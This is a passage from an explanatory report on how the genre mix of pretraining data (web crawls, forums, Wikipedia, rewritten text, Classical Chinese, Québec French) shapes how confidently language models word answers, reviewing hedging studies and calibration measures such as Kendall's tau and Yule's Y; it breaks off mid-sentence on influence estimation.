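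Zhou and colleagues also read samples of the posts. In 34 of 100 questions containing "I'm sure", the writer was admitting ignorance or trying to fit in, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Of 100 posts that used "100%", only three expressed complete certainty, and 44 contained a negation, such as "I'm not 100% sure". This could explain why GPT-3's accuracy usually peaked when the confidence stated in the prompt was 70% to 90% and fell when it was 100%.

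The link between the Pile and the models' behaviour is a correlation, since nobody retrained a model on an altered Stack Exchange to see whether the effect went away. The experiment also measured how markers in a prompt change the answer, whereas a default tone concerns the markers a model produces itself. It showed directly that expressions of certainty in a prompt can shift accuracy in the opposite direction to their literal meaning.

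### How developers set the genre weights

The starting weights, such as the 60/30/10 of the invented example, come from the data mixture. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define the training distribution as a weighted sum,

$$\mathbb{P}_{k} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\,\mathbb{P}_i$$

where P_i is the distribution of text in source i and k_i is the chance that a training sample comes from that source. The simplest common rule makes each weight proportional to the amount of text available. Developers also often give extra weight to sources that they consider high in quality, such as Wikipedia.

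The proportions can be surprising. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, list the contents of Dolma 1.7, an open collection of about 2.1 trillion tokens. Some of its main sources, grouped by kind, are:

| Source | Billions of tokens | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| General web crawls | 1,726 | 79% |
| Academic papers | 85 | 4% |
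| Reddit | 76 | 3.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 17 | 0.8% |
| News crawls | 14 | 0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 3.7 | 0.2% |

Reddit supplies about 20 times as much text as Wikipedia. For OLMo 1.7, an ancestor of Olmo 3, the developers doubled the weight of Wikipedia and halved the weight of one large web crawl, but Wikipedia still made up only about half a percent of the training text. If models sound like encyclopedias, Wikipedia's share of that text probably isn't the whole reason.

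Small changes in method can shift these shares a lot. Held and colleagues compared nine existing ways of setting the weights, judging them by performance on coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge, not tone. The best was UniMax, which spreads training as evenly as possible across sources while limiting how often it repeats any of them. In a run of 100 billion tokens with no repeats, UniMax would use all 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, raising its share about twentyfold to 3.7%. Stack Exchange's share would also rise, to more than 5%, so the overall effect on hedging is hard to predict.

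General web crawls contain every genre, so knowing that a text came from one reveals little about its genre. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built a classifier that sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The formats are close to genres and include "Knowledge Article", "Academic Writing", "News Article", "Comment Section" and "Q&A Forum". Topic and format were nearly independent in a collection of 200 billion tokens, so a researcher studying tone could change the mix of formats while keeping the subject matter roughly constant.

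Quality filters score each page and keep the best, which changes the mixture of genres without anyone choosing to. Researchers used the classifier to measure this change for two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by how educational they seem, and DCLM-fasttext scores them by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters increased the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, though by different amounts. DCLM-fasttext also kept far more comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu did.

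Filtering therefore favours some genres that contain many hedges, such as research articles and Stack Exchange answers, as well as knowledge articles and tutorials, which probably contain few. Because the filter uses GPT-4 conversations as a model of quality, it may also favour pages that already sound like an AI assistant. Such pages could affect a base model's tone, as could the assistant-style text in Olmo 3's midtraining. Wettig and colleagues did not test this.

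Filters also select pages within each genre. When the team copied only FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats and chose pages at random within them, they recovered 84% of the filter's average benefit on benchmarks. For DCLM-fasttext they recovered only 35%, so most of its benefit came from which pages it chose within each topic and format. In the mixture formula, such a filter could change the hedging rate inside a genre as well as the genre's weight, for example by keeping confident forum answers more often than tentative ones.

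Some developers optimise the mixture directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to the results, and used it to predict the best mixture for a given test. The predicted mixture for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, had much more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums. The one for HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, had more tutorials. A developer who switched from one target to the other would change how much hedged text the model is trained on, probably without noticing.

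### Rewriting web pages in another style

Developers increasingly use one language model to rewrite web pages before training another on them. Rewriting could be the most direct influence on genre weights, because it changes a page's register while keeping most of its information. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen kinds of rewriting, including Wikipedia-style paraphrase, textbook-like passages, tutorials, FAQs, and tables. For each kind, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on half rewritten and half original text.

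Models trained on ordinary filtered web text averaged 13.8 on the team's 12 benchmarks. Wikipedia-style text (13.1) and textbook-like passages (11.8) did worse, while questions with answers (14.6), tables (14.8) and worked mathematics problems (15.3) did better. If developers follow these results, question-and-answer text may become the fastest-growing genre in pretraining data. A user's question to a chatbot resembles that genre more than it resembles an encyclopedia entry, so the tone of the answers could strongly affect the model's default tone. Because a language model writes those answers, the new model would learn part of its tone from an older one.

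Niklaus and colleagues released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text, and they cite an earlier project that rewrote two trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's models. About 6.5 trillion of them were rewritten web text, some of it turned into questions and answers and some put in a different style.

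Rewriting may remove hedges, but the evidence for this is indirect. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote each web document as an English Wikipedia article. The rewritten versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for a typical original, partly because of a 1,024-token cap. A phrase like "I might be wrong about this" is an obvious candidate for removal when the instructions call for an encyclopedia article.

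In the invented example, suppose a developer rewrites half of the forum text in encyclopedic style, and the new text has the encyclopedia's hedging rate. The weights become 75% encyclopedic, 15% forum and 10% academic, and the chance of a hedge when the context has no clue to genre falls from 12.5% to 9.5%. After the casually worded question, it falls only from 22.75% to about 20.4%, because the prompt still strongly suggests a forum. On these numbers, changing the mixture has the most effect when the prompt has few clues to its genre.

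### Training with source addresses

Normally a model has to infer a document's genre from its text. Several teams have instead given the model the document's source during pretraining, which fills in g in the mixture formula. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document, but did not train the model to predict the address. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

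A model with 1.6 billion parameters that saw each document's web address during training needed a third less data to match the average benchmark score of ordinary training. Scrambling each address into a random string worked just as well, which suggests that the model benefited from knowing which documents came from the same site. It could learn what each site's text was like from the text itself.

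The addresses also steered the finished model. Starting its context with en.wikipedia.org made its output less toxic. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. The same network, with the same stored information, produced both scores. The separation in the invented example is therefore too neat, because changing the apparent genre can change how often a model gives the right answer as well as how it words the answer.

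Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested the same idea with a model of similar size and compared full addresses with labels for quality, topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training, and the gain on benchmarks appeared only when the prompt included several worked examples. They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' recipe, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite. They also found that both addresses and labels could steer a model's style, and that format labels worked well for this.

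One of their examples comes close to testing register. They gave the model the words "Paris is known for" with three different web addresses. With *The New York Times*'s address, it produced a numbered list of short facts. With Reddit's, it became chatty ("What if I told you that there is a community of actors"). With a medical news site's, it credited Paris with the discovery of insulin, which took place in Toronto. None of the three continuations contains a hedge, not even the false ones. Each is a single sample, and the team had amplified the address's influence beyond its normal strength, so the examples show that register can change, but not how often hedging would change with it.

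An experiment on artificial text suggests that language models learn to infer a text's source from the text alone, as the mixture formula requires. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text generated from formal grammars, with and without labels describing its source. The models trained with labels were worse than the others at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt, and about as good when the prompt was long.

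Research on which part of the label matters is still early. *Beyond URLs* (2025) splits a web address into the site name, which usually indicates format and quality, and the rest, which usually indicates topic, and finds that both parts help. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping source information with news articles gives a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose answers differ by country. It suggests that source-type labels could help a model choose between formal and colloquial usage, but does not test this.

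Neither Gao and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues counted hedges. A researcher could do so simply and cheaply by asking a model trained with web addresses the same factual questions under the addresses of an encyclopedia, a forum and a journal, then recording both the hedges and the correct answers. Gao and colleagues have released their models, so the experiment would not require a new training run.

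## Experiments that train models on one kind of text

The most direct way to test whether genre affects how certain a model sounds is to train models on different genres and count their hedges. Researchers have done these two steps in separate studies but have not combined them. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), Chen, Lian and colleagues counted hedges in the output of models with different training data, but the data differed in language as well as genre, so the effect of genre can't be isolated. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on single registers of web text, but tested only how well they answered multiple-choice questions.

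### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used from antiquity to the early twentieth century. They first removed every English letter and Arabic numeral from the corpus, which spans many genres, including histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, medical works and about 345,000 poems. The model had no post-training, so any hedges in its output must come from pretraining.

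The researchers first tested whether the model had learned any history. They wrote 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented events, and 92 about real events with an invented detail added. In one of the real events, the general Huo Qubing marches out of Longxi. In one of the invented events, the Tang emperor Taizong orders a campaign against the Arab Empire. In one of the mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying.

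For each prompt they calculated the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

N is the number of tokens in the prompt, and q is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 31 means the model was about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely ones.

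The average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented events and 132.8 for the mixed prompts. The last two are 2.39 and 4.24 times the average for real events. With 92 prompts in each group, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

None of the complete real prompts appeared more than once in the corpus, so the model had not simply memorised them, but it had seen parts of them. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi occurs 40 times, while the one about a campaign against the Arabs never occurs. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a model that has learned some history will assign a higher probability to the right general in the right place. A difference in perplexity doesn't show that the model treats the invented events as false, because a phrase like "the art of flying" would be unlikely in almost any account of an examination.

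### "This foolish minister does not know"

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model's wording reflected what it had learned by generating 30 to 50 continuations of each question and searching them for phrases such as "do not know", "have not heard" and "some say". They did this at seven checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. On average, the phrases appeared in 8.3% of continuations of familiar questions and 3.5% of continuations of unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the pattern a model would show if it hedged because it was unsure.

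The researchers attribute the result to courtly manners. In the Chinese histories, officials often begin an answer with 臣愚不知, "this foolish minister does not know", and then give detailed and confident advice. The phrase shows respect, though it looks like an admission of ignorance. The model could have learned that it belongs in a certain kind of dialogue, which familiar questions resemble more closely than questions about modern technology. When the prompt was "What is the internet?", one continuation read like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing and transport, with punishments for the officials in charge. In the mixture formula, a familiar question would give more weight to a genre full of humble phrases.

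This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the hedges were courtly formulas. Their keyword count would also include phrases that aren't hedges, such as a chronicle's report that a general did not know about an ambush. Histories make up more than a quarter of the corpus, so the model probably produces many sentences like this.

The gap between 8.3% and 3.5% is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.023 suggests. That value comes from comparing the two rates across the seven checkpoints as if they were independent measurements, but all seven come from one training run, and each checkpoint keeps most of what the previous one had learned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result suggestive. A second model trained from a different random starting point might show a smaller gap or none.

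The checkpoints are more useful for tracking how the model changed during training. The perplexity ratio between invented and real history rose from 1.21 to 1.50, though this was measured on only three prompts per group. As the model learned more history, its rate of hedging on unfamiliar questions moved between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend.

### English and Japanese models

Chen and colleagues then ran similar tests on seven existing base models. Four were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, and three were Japanese models from the Tokyo company rinna. Each model received a set of factual questions and continued each one 30 times. The English set had 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese set had five of each.

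| Model | Parameters | Language | Hedges, familiar questions | Hedges, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' model | 318 million | Classical Chinese | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | English | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | English | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | English | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | English | 2.7% | 4.7% |
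| rinna Small | 110 million | Japanese | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | Japanese | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | Japanese | 0.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 hedged in roughly 3% to 6% of its continuations, and the Japanese models almost never did. None of the seven models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. When GPT-2 XL was given a sentence to complete about the population of Mars, it gave 6.6 billion and added a population density.

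The Classical Chinese model hedged about as often as GPT-2 on unfamiliar questions and stood out only on familiar ones, so its courtly corpus does not seem to have made it more hesitant in general. If the difference on familiar questions is real, it better supports the idea that a model learns to hedge in particular contexts than the idea that each corpus gives it one fixed level of caution.

The four versions of GPT-2 share the same training data, so comparing them is also a small test of whether a model's size affects its tone. The perplexity ratio between invented and real history rose steadily with size, from 1.70 to 2.51, but hedging showed no clear trend. Only the largest model hedged more on unfamiliar questions, and that difference could easily be chance. With so few questions, the test could also have missed a modest real effect.

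The comparison between perplexity and hedging has another weakness. For GPT-2 and the rinna models, the researchers measured perplexity on statements about history and hedging on a separate set of questions, so they did not show that a model was internally unsure about the same items on which it failed to hedge. Some of the published samples also start from a false premise, such as Napoleon sending the first email. A base model predicts how a text continues, and someone who had written that opening would probably carry on with the joke. The model may therefore continue confidently whether or not it could recognise the error.

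### Do data conventions "entirely" determine hedging?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training data "entirely" determine how often a model hedges, and that the model's knowledge plays no part. Their results are consistent with the data having a large influence. But they did not count hedges in any of the three training corpora, and they would need at least those counts to show that nothing else has an influence.

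Chen and colleagues attribute the Japanese models' infrequent hedging to their training on Wikipedia, which contains few hedges. However, Wikipedia was only part of the training data. *Release of Pre-Trained Models for the Japanese Language* (Sawada, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists Wikipedia and two collections of web pages, CC-100 and mC4, as the sources for rinna's Japanese models. The model card for the largest one, *japanese-gpt-1b* (Zhao and Sawada, 2022), also lists all three, whereas Chen and colleagues mention only Wikipedia and CC-100.

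The web collections are much larger than Wikipedia. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, put the Japanese part of CC-100 at about 25.8 billion characters and that of mC4 at about 239.7 billion. The Japanese Wikipedia text they used for their own models came to about 1.6 billion tokens. Even at three characters per token, that would be less than a fifth the size of the Japanese part of CC-100 and about 2% the size of mC4's. The rinna team may have given Wikipedia extra weight, but they did not publish the proportions.

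The way CC-100 was filtered supports Chen and colleagues' account. According to Okazaki and colleagues, its makers kept web pages to which a language model trained on Wikipedia assigned high probability. This filter would favour pages that read somewhat like an encyclopedia, so Wikipedia's style could have had more influence than its size alone would give it. Nobody has measured whether the filtering removed hedges.

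The description of GPT-2's data as "Reddit/web text" is also easy to misread. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* explains that OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, and excluded Wikipedia. The data were therefore mostly articles and other linked pages, not Reddit discussions, so GPT-2's hedging rate is weak evidence of how forum text affects hedging. The rinna models also learned largely from web pages, so the English and Japanese corpora may differ less in genre than readers would expect from their labels.

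They do differ in language, which could itself affect hedging, but the available evidence suggests that this would push the results in the opposite direction. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite research showing that Japanese speakers use hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" by default, while Mandarin speakers tend to use more boosters, which express certainty. The researchers then prompted GPT-4o to answer exam questions in five languages and include an expression of certainty or doubt each time. Hedges made up 59% of these expressions in Japanese but only about 4% in English. In Mandarin, 80% were boosters.

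The rinna models hedged less than GPT-2, though they should have hedged more if language were the main influence. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues, but the rinna experiment is not very similar to Rathi and colleagues' test of GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been through post-training, and Rathi and colleagues showed it ten examples, half of them certain and half uncertain. They measured which expressions the model chose when it had to use one, while the rinna experiment measured whether the models used any. Modern Mandarin is also an imperfect guide to Classical Chinese.

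More seriously, the keyword search may have missed Japanese hedges. Japanese writers often signal doubt or hearsay at the end of a sentence. Chen and colleagues translate one sample as a flat statement that the sixteenth-century warlord Oda Nobunaga used mobile phones to command battles, but the Japanese sentence ends in *to iu*, roughly "it is said that". At least five of the 24 Japanese samples they print contain such expressions, including *sō desu* ("I hear") and *to sarete imasu* ("is held to be").

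These endings mark a claim as hearsay without naming a source, and the CoNLL annotators would probably have marked English equivalents in Wikipedia as uncertain. The researchers give examples of the English phrases they searched for but not the Japanese ones, so it is unclear whether the search covered such endings. The printed samples also come from different prompts than the hedging test. Still, if a fifth of those samples contain a hearsay ending, "almost never hedges" is probably too strong a description of these models.

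The Japanese test was also very small. 0.7% of 150 continuations is a single one, and the three models together produced three hedges in 900 continuations. These came from only ten questions, so wording that discouraged hedges in one question would have affected all 30 of its continuations. Another ten questions might have given a noticeably different rate.

The study's best-supported result is that these small base models showed no clear tendency to hedge more when a question was unfamiliar, as one would expect from next-word prediction. The study also makes it plausible that a model can learn from its corpus to use humble phrases as a polite convention. It doesn't establish how much of the difference between the models comes from genre, because genre, language, size and test procedure all varied together.

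### Uncertainty markers that follow accuracy

Chen and colleagues also argue that language modelling alone does not teach a model to express ignorance, and that doing so requires an explicit training signal such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *It's All Training* (2026) suggests that pretraining text can supply such a signal if its writers mark certainty consistently. The study trained models in a single stage on SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset. The dataset includes reasoning traces in which a model recalls facts before answering, with symbols that mark individual claims as confident or uncertain.

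The researchers generated new traces and sorted them by whether they contained mostly confident or mostly uncertain symbols, leaving out ties. They then scored the output's factual precision, which is the share of its individual claims that were correct. In models with 350 million parameters or more, traces with mostly uncertain symbols had lower precision. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, precision was 0.17 in both groups. Models of every size made fewer factual claims in traces with mostly uncertain symbols.

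This newer experiment does measure expressed uncertainty in models trained on a particular kind of text, and its result differs from that of the Classical Chinese study. This is probably because the symbols in SYNTH have only one meaning, whereas "this foolish minister does not know" can express ignorance, modesty or respect. Model size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-2 XL is well above the size at which the symbols became informative and still showed no clear link between unfamiliarity and hedging.

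The result is limited as evidence about genre because *It's All Training* did not compare encyclopedic text with forum text or any other register, and special symbols in a reasoning trace are not the same as a "perhaps" in an answer. The model may also have learned that certain topics usually come with symbols of uncertainty and are hard to get right. The symbols would then be useful to a reader even if the model could not detect gaps in its own knowledge.

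### Models trained on a single web register

Myntti and colleagues came much closer to isolating genre. They used a classifier to label each page in a large collection of English web pages by register, then trained 12 models on different registers. The models all had the same architecture and 1.71 billion parameters, and each trained on about 100 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained another model on a random sample of the whole collection.

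The researchers used a version of the collection whose makers had removed duplicates but kept pages that looked low in quality. Quality filters favour some registers over others, which would have made the comparison less fair. Some registers were scarce, so the model for interviews and speeches was trained on its 32 billion tokens about three times, and the model for lyrics and poems was trained on its 20 billion about five times.

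The researchers tested each model on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, covering science, general knowledge, social situations and physical common sense. The average accuracy at the end of training was:

| Training text | Typical content | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and information combined | Pages that fit both registers | 46.5% |
| Whole collection | Natural mixture of registers | 45.7% |
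| Description | Accounts of a person or thing | 45.2% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | Recipes, guides | 44.7% |
| Narrative | News, personal blogs | 44.1% |
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 43.1% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 42.2% |
| News | News articles only | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 39.3% |
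| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 35.8% |

The researchers were surprised that opinion text did as well as how-to guides and slightly better than the register that includes wikis, and that news did worse than forums. The news result contrasts with de la Rosa and colleagues' research on Norwegian models.

The order of neighbouring rows means little, because Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each kind of text, and the testing software reported standard errors of about three percentage points for its own version of these averages. The gap between descriptions and song lyrics is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between wikis and forums is not.

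Rankings also depended on the test. The how-to model was among the best at physical common sense and at choosing the right ending for a description of an everyday activity, but among the worst on MMLU, the exam in school and university subjects. The informational model showed the reverse pattern and led on MMLU and school science. Narrative text helped with questions about social situations, but the narrative model barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. The opinion model did well on questions about social situations and everyday knowledge.

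These patterns mostly make sense, because recipes describe how objects behave and wikis contain facts that appear in exams. They also partly match the predictions of Wettig and colleagues, whose best mixture for HellaSwag, a test about everyday activities, contained extra tutorials.

Next, the researchers combined registers in equal parts. The first mixture, of instructions, descriptions and pages that fit both registers, scored 46.6%. Adding opinion text raised the score to 47.5%, the highest in the study. Adding narrative then lowered it slightly to 47.2%, and adding forums lowered it to 46.4%. Adding interviews and speeches left it almost unchanged at 46.5%. Each addition also reduced the share of every register already in the mixture, so forum text may not be harmful in itself. It may have displaced text that was more useful for these tests.

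These results don't measure how certain the models sound. In a multiple-choice test, the model selects one of the answers provided, so a model that often says "I think" can score the same as one that never does. The table is therefore not evidence that opinion text makes a model sound confident or that forum text makes it sound cautious.

The results are still relevant to tone, because a developer who followed them to improve accuracy would add opinion pages and remove forum pages, and both registers probably contain many first-person hedges and boosters. This would change the sources from which the model learns to express certainty, though the overall effect on tone is hard to guess.

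The results also show that changing the register of the training text changes which facts a model learns. If the how-to model hedged more than the informational model about history, it might have copied the tone of its training data, or it might have learned less history. Researchers who compare hedging between such models will need questions that both can answer about equally well. The informational and forum models could be a useful pair, since their average scores differ by less than a percentage point, but researchers would still need to match them on individual topics.

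### From formal to informal French

Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, gave existing models further pretraining on French from Québec, using formal text alone, informal text alone and mixtures of the two. The formal text came from literature, Wikipedia articles about Québec and a newspaper. The informal text came mainly from web forums, with some social media, video comments and transcribed speech. Each training run used 30 million tokens, and only the proportions of formal and informal text changed.

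The main test asked models to choose the correct meaning of 4,633 Québec expressions from ten options. The researchers ran the full range of mixtures on CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters:

| Formal text | Informal text | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 35.7 |
| 75% | 25% | 33.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 33.7 |
| 25% | 75% | 32.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 28.2 |
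| No further training | | 27.5 |

The score fell at every step as informal text replaced formal text, but grammar scores showed no such trend. Doubling the amount of training with the half-and-half mixture raised the score by only 0.1, to 33.8, so the kind of text mattered more than the quantity.

The researchers also compared the two extreme mixtures on eight other models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across all nine models, those trained on formal text scored 5.3 points higher on average than those trained on informal text. Training only on informal text made eight of the nine worse at understanding Québec expressions than before, which is odd, since one might expect local forums to teach a model local expressions. The same training made all nine better at understanding standard French expressions, by 5 points on average.

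The formal mixtures probably did well mainly because they contained more literature, not because they were formal. In a further experiment, the researchers removed one genre at a time from the full corpus and kept the training budget constant. Removing literature lowered CroissantLLM's score from 33.7 to 28.3, almost back to its starting score. Removing Wikipedia, which had twice as many tokens as literature, left the score at 33.8, and removing the newspaper raised it to 34.8. Khan and colleagues suggest that older literary works contain more of the traditional expressions in the test, but they did not check this.

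A researcher studying hedging could easily make the same mistake. Research articles and textbooks are both formal, but Hyland found far more hedging in the articles. If the researcher varied only the share of "formal" text, they could find a strong effect, a weak one or none, depending on which formal genres that text included.

Khan and colleagues did not test generated text, so their results don't show whether a model trained on forums would write more informally, let alone hedge more. They also froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, which may have limited how much the larger models could change. Their 30 million training tokens are far fewer than the billions used in pretraining, so a full pretraining mixture could have quite different effects.

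Their results are a reason to be cautious about perplexity. The CroissantLLM run without literature had the lowest perplexity on Québec French of any run (10.46, compared with 15.91 for the full corpus) but almost the worst score on Québec expressions. The researchers attribute this to the remaining text being simpler and easier to predict. Chen and colleagues avoided some of this problem by comparing prompts within a single model, but the wording of their invented events may have been harder to predict for reasons unrelated to historical knowledge. In their two smallest Japanese models, real events had a higher average perplexity than invented ones, though the differences were not statistically significant.

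## Tracing a model's confidence to its training documents

Training models on chosen genres is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for commercial models. Researchers can instead study a model that has already been trained. They can count expressions of certainty in public text and check whether the model uses the same ones most often, or they can use the model's gradients to estimate which documents would make a particular statement of confidence more likely. Studies using each method have found signs that training data affect how models express confidence, but none has connected a model's tone with a genre.

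### Counting markers in public text

Ulmer and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data of commercial models, so they used public collections instead: 10,000 news articles, 1,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older works. A program counted the percentages in these texts and the markers from a long list, including hedges, boosters and a few neutral expressions such as "can".

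The number 100 was especially common in news articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in papers. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100% in the Pile. Many of these percentages come from computer code or from phrases like "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval", and have nothing to do with how sure a writer is. A model that learned these frequencies might still favour the same numbers when asked how confident it is. That would fit the round values that Terranova and colleagues observed, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

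The marker counts are less reliable than the number counts. The list of boosters includes "will", "should", "fact" and "likely", but "will" in a news article usually refers to the future, and "likely" weakens a claim more often than it strengthens one. The program also converted all text to lowercase, so it could not distinguish the hedge "may" from the month. Annotating by hand would avoid such errors but would be very slow for collections this large.

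The sample also has no encyclopedia text. People most often blame Wikipedia for models' plain assertions, so the counts can't be used to test that explanation.

Ulmer and colleagues ran the same program on 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets. Boosters outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, more than half of the markers were neutral or ambiguous. Some of the extra boosters may come from the word list, because advice and instructions often contain "should" and "will". If the difference is real, a model could learn to sound certain from its finetuning examples even if its pretraining text was cautious.

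### What the correlations measure

The next step was to compare these counts with what models write. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 questions from each of several subject areas in the MMLU exam. They ranked the markers by how often they appeared in the answers and compared that ranking with the one from each text collection, using Kendall's tau:

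$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of pairs of markers that come in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that come in the opposite order. If "may" is more common than "perhaps" in both Reddit comments and the models' answers, that pair adds one to C. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

For markers, tau was between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means two thirds to three quarters of the pairs were in the same order, compared with half by chance. For percentages, tau was between 0.06 and 0.47, so the weakest match was hardly better than chance. The figures for books are especially unreliable because 79% of the whole-number percentages never appear in the Gutenberg sample.

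The positive correlations for markers are weak evidence that the models learned their habits from these genres. "Will" and "may" are common in almost any English text, while "it is beyond dispute that" is rare, so marker frequencies in two unrelated collections would probably also correlate to some extent. The study reports no correlations between the four collections, which would have provided a baseline. Because the models' answers correlated with all four, the result doesn't identify news, books, papers or Reddit as the likely source.

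Tau also compares only the order of the markers, not how often they occur. Suppose Reddit users hedge a quarter of their claims and a model hedges one in a hundred. If both use "I think" more often than "maybe" and "maybe" more often than "perhaps", tau for those three hedges would be 1, even though the model sounds far more certain. The correlations therefore concern only which markers a model uses when it uses any, and its default tone depends at least as much on how often it uses none.

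### The same questions in different roles

Ulmer and colleagues also tested whether a model's wording depends on whom it is supposedly talking to. They gave the same six models 250 trivia questions in a neutral setting and in eight roles, such as an employee answering a boss, a suspect answering an interrogator, and a citizen answering a monarch. The prompt told the model to choose whether to express its confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all.

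In the neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in either words or percentages, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it and often used both words and percentages, despite the instruction to pick one. According to research the study cites, people also hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status. The courtly phrases in the Classical Chinese model's output may likewise depend on the listener.

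The questions were identical in every role, so differences in what the models had learned can't explain the change. But the experiment doesn't show where the models learned to change their wording, because the role descriptions also contained instructions, such as to impress the boss or to answer with scientific precision, and instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions. The subject of the question also affected whether the models used words or numbers, though the effect varied by model.

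### Yule's Y

Expected calibration error works for percentages, and in these tests it reached 44%. For words, Ulmer and colleagues used a measure called Yule's Y, which compares how hedges and boosters are distributed between right and wrong answers. An invented model that marked its certainty in 100 answers might produce these counts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With a booster | 40 (a) | 10 (b) |
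| With a hedge | 20 (c) | 30 (d) |

The formula is

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

Here ad is 1,200 and bc is 200, so Y is about 0.42. Y would be 1 if all the boosters were on right answers and all the hedges on wrong ones, −1 if the reverse were true, and 0 if hedged and boosted answers were equally accurate. The formula printed in the study combines the four counts differently and gives zero divided by zero in the case the study describes as perfect, so it is probably a misprint.

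The models' scores covered the whole range, from perfect use of markers to the reverse of what a reader would expect, and the same model could score very differently in different roles. Some extreme scores may come from small counts. If the invented model had hedged only three times, always on wrong answers, Y would be 1 even if a third of its boosted answers were wrong.

Yule's Y also leaves out every answer that has neither a hedge nor a booster. A model could state hundreds of falsehoods without either and still score 1 on the few answers that had one. The measure is useful for checking whether a model's hedges are informative, but it can't show whether the model hedges enough.

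### How influence estimation works

Word counts can't link a single answer to particular documents. The ideal test would be to remove a document from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. Doing this for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients.

A gradient describes how the loss on a text would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. A small training step on document d moves the parameters w against the gradient of d, and the loss on another text x becomes approximately

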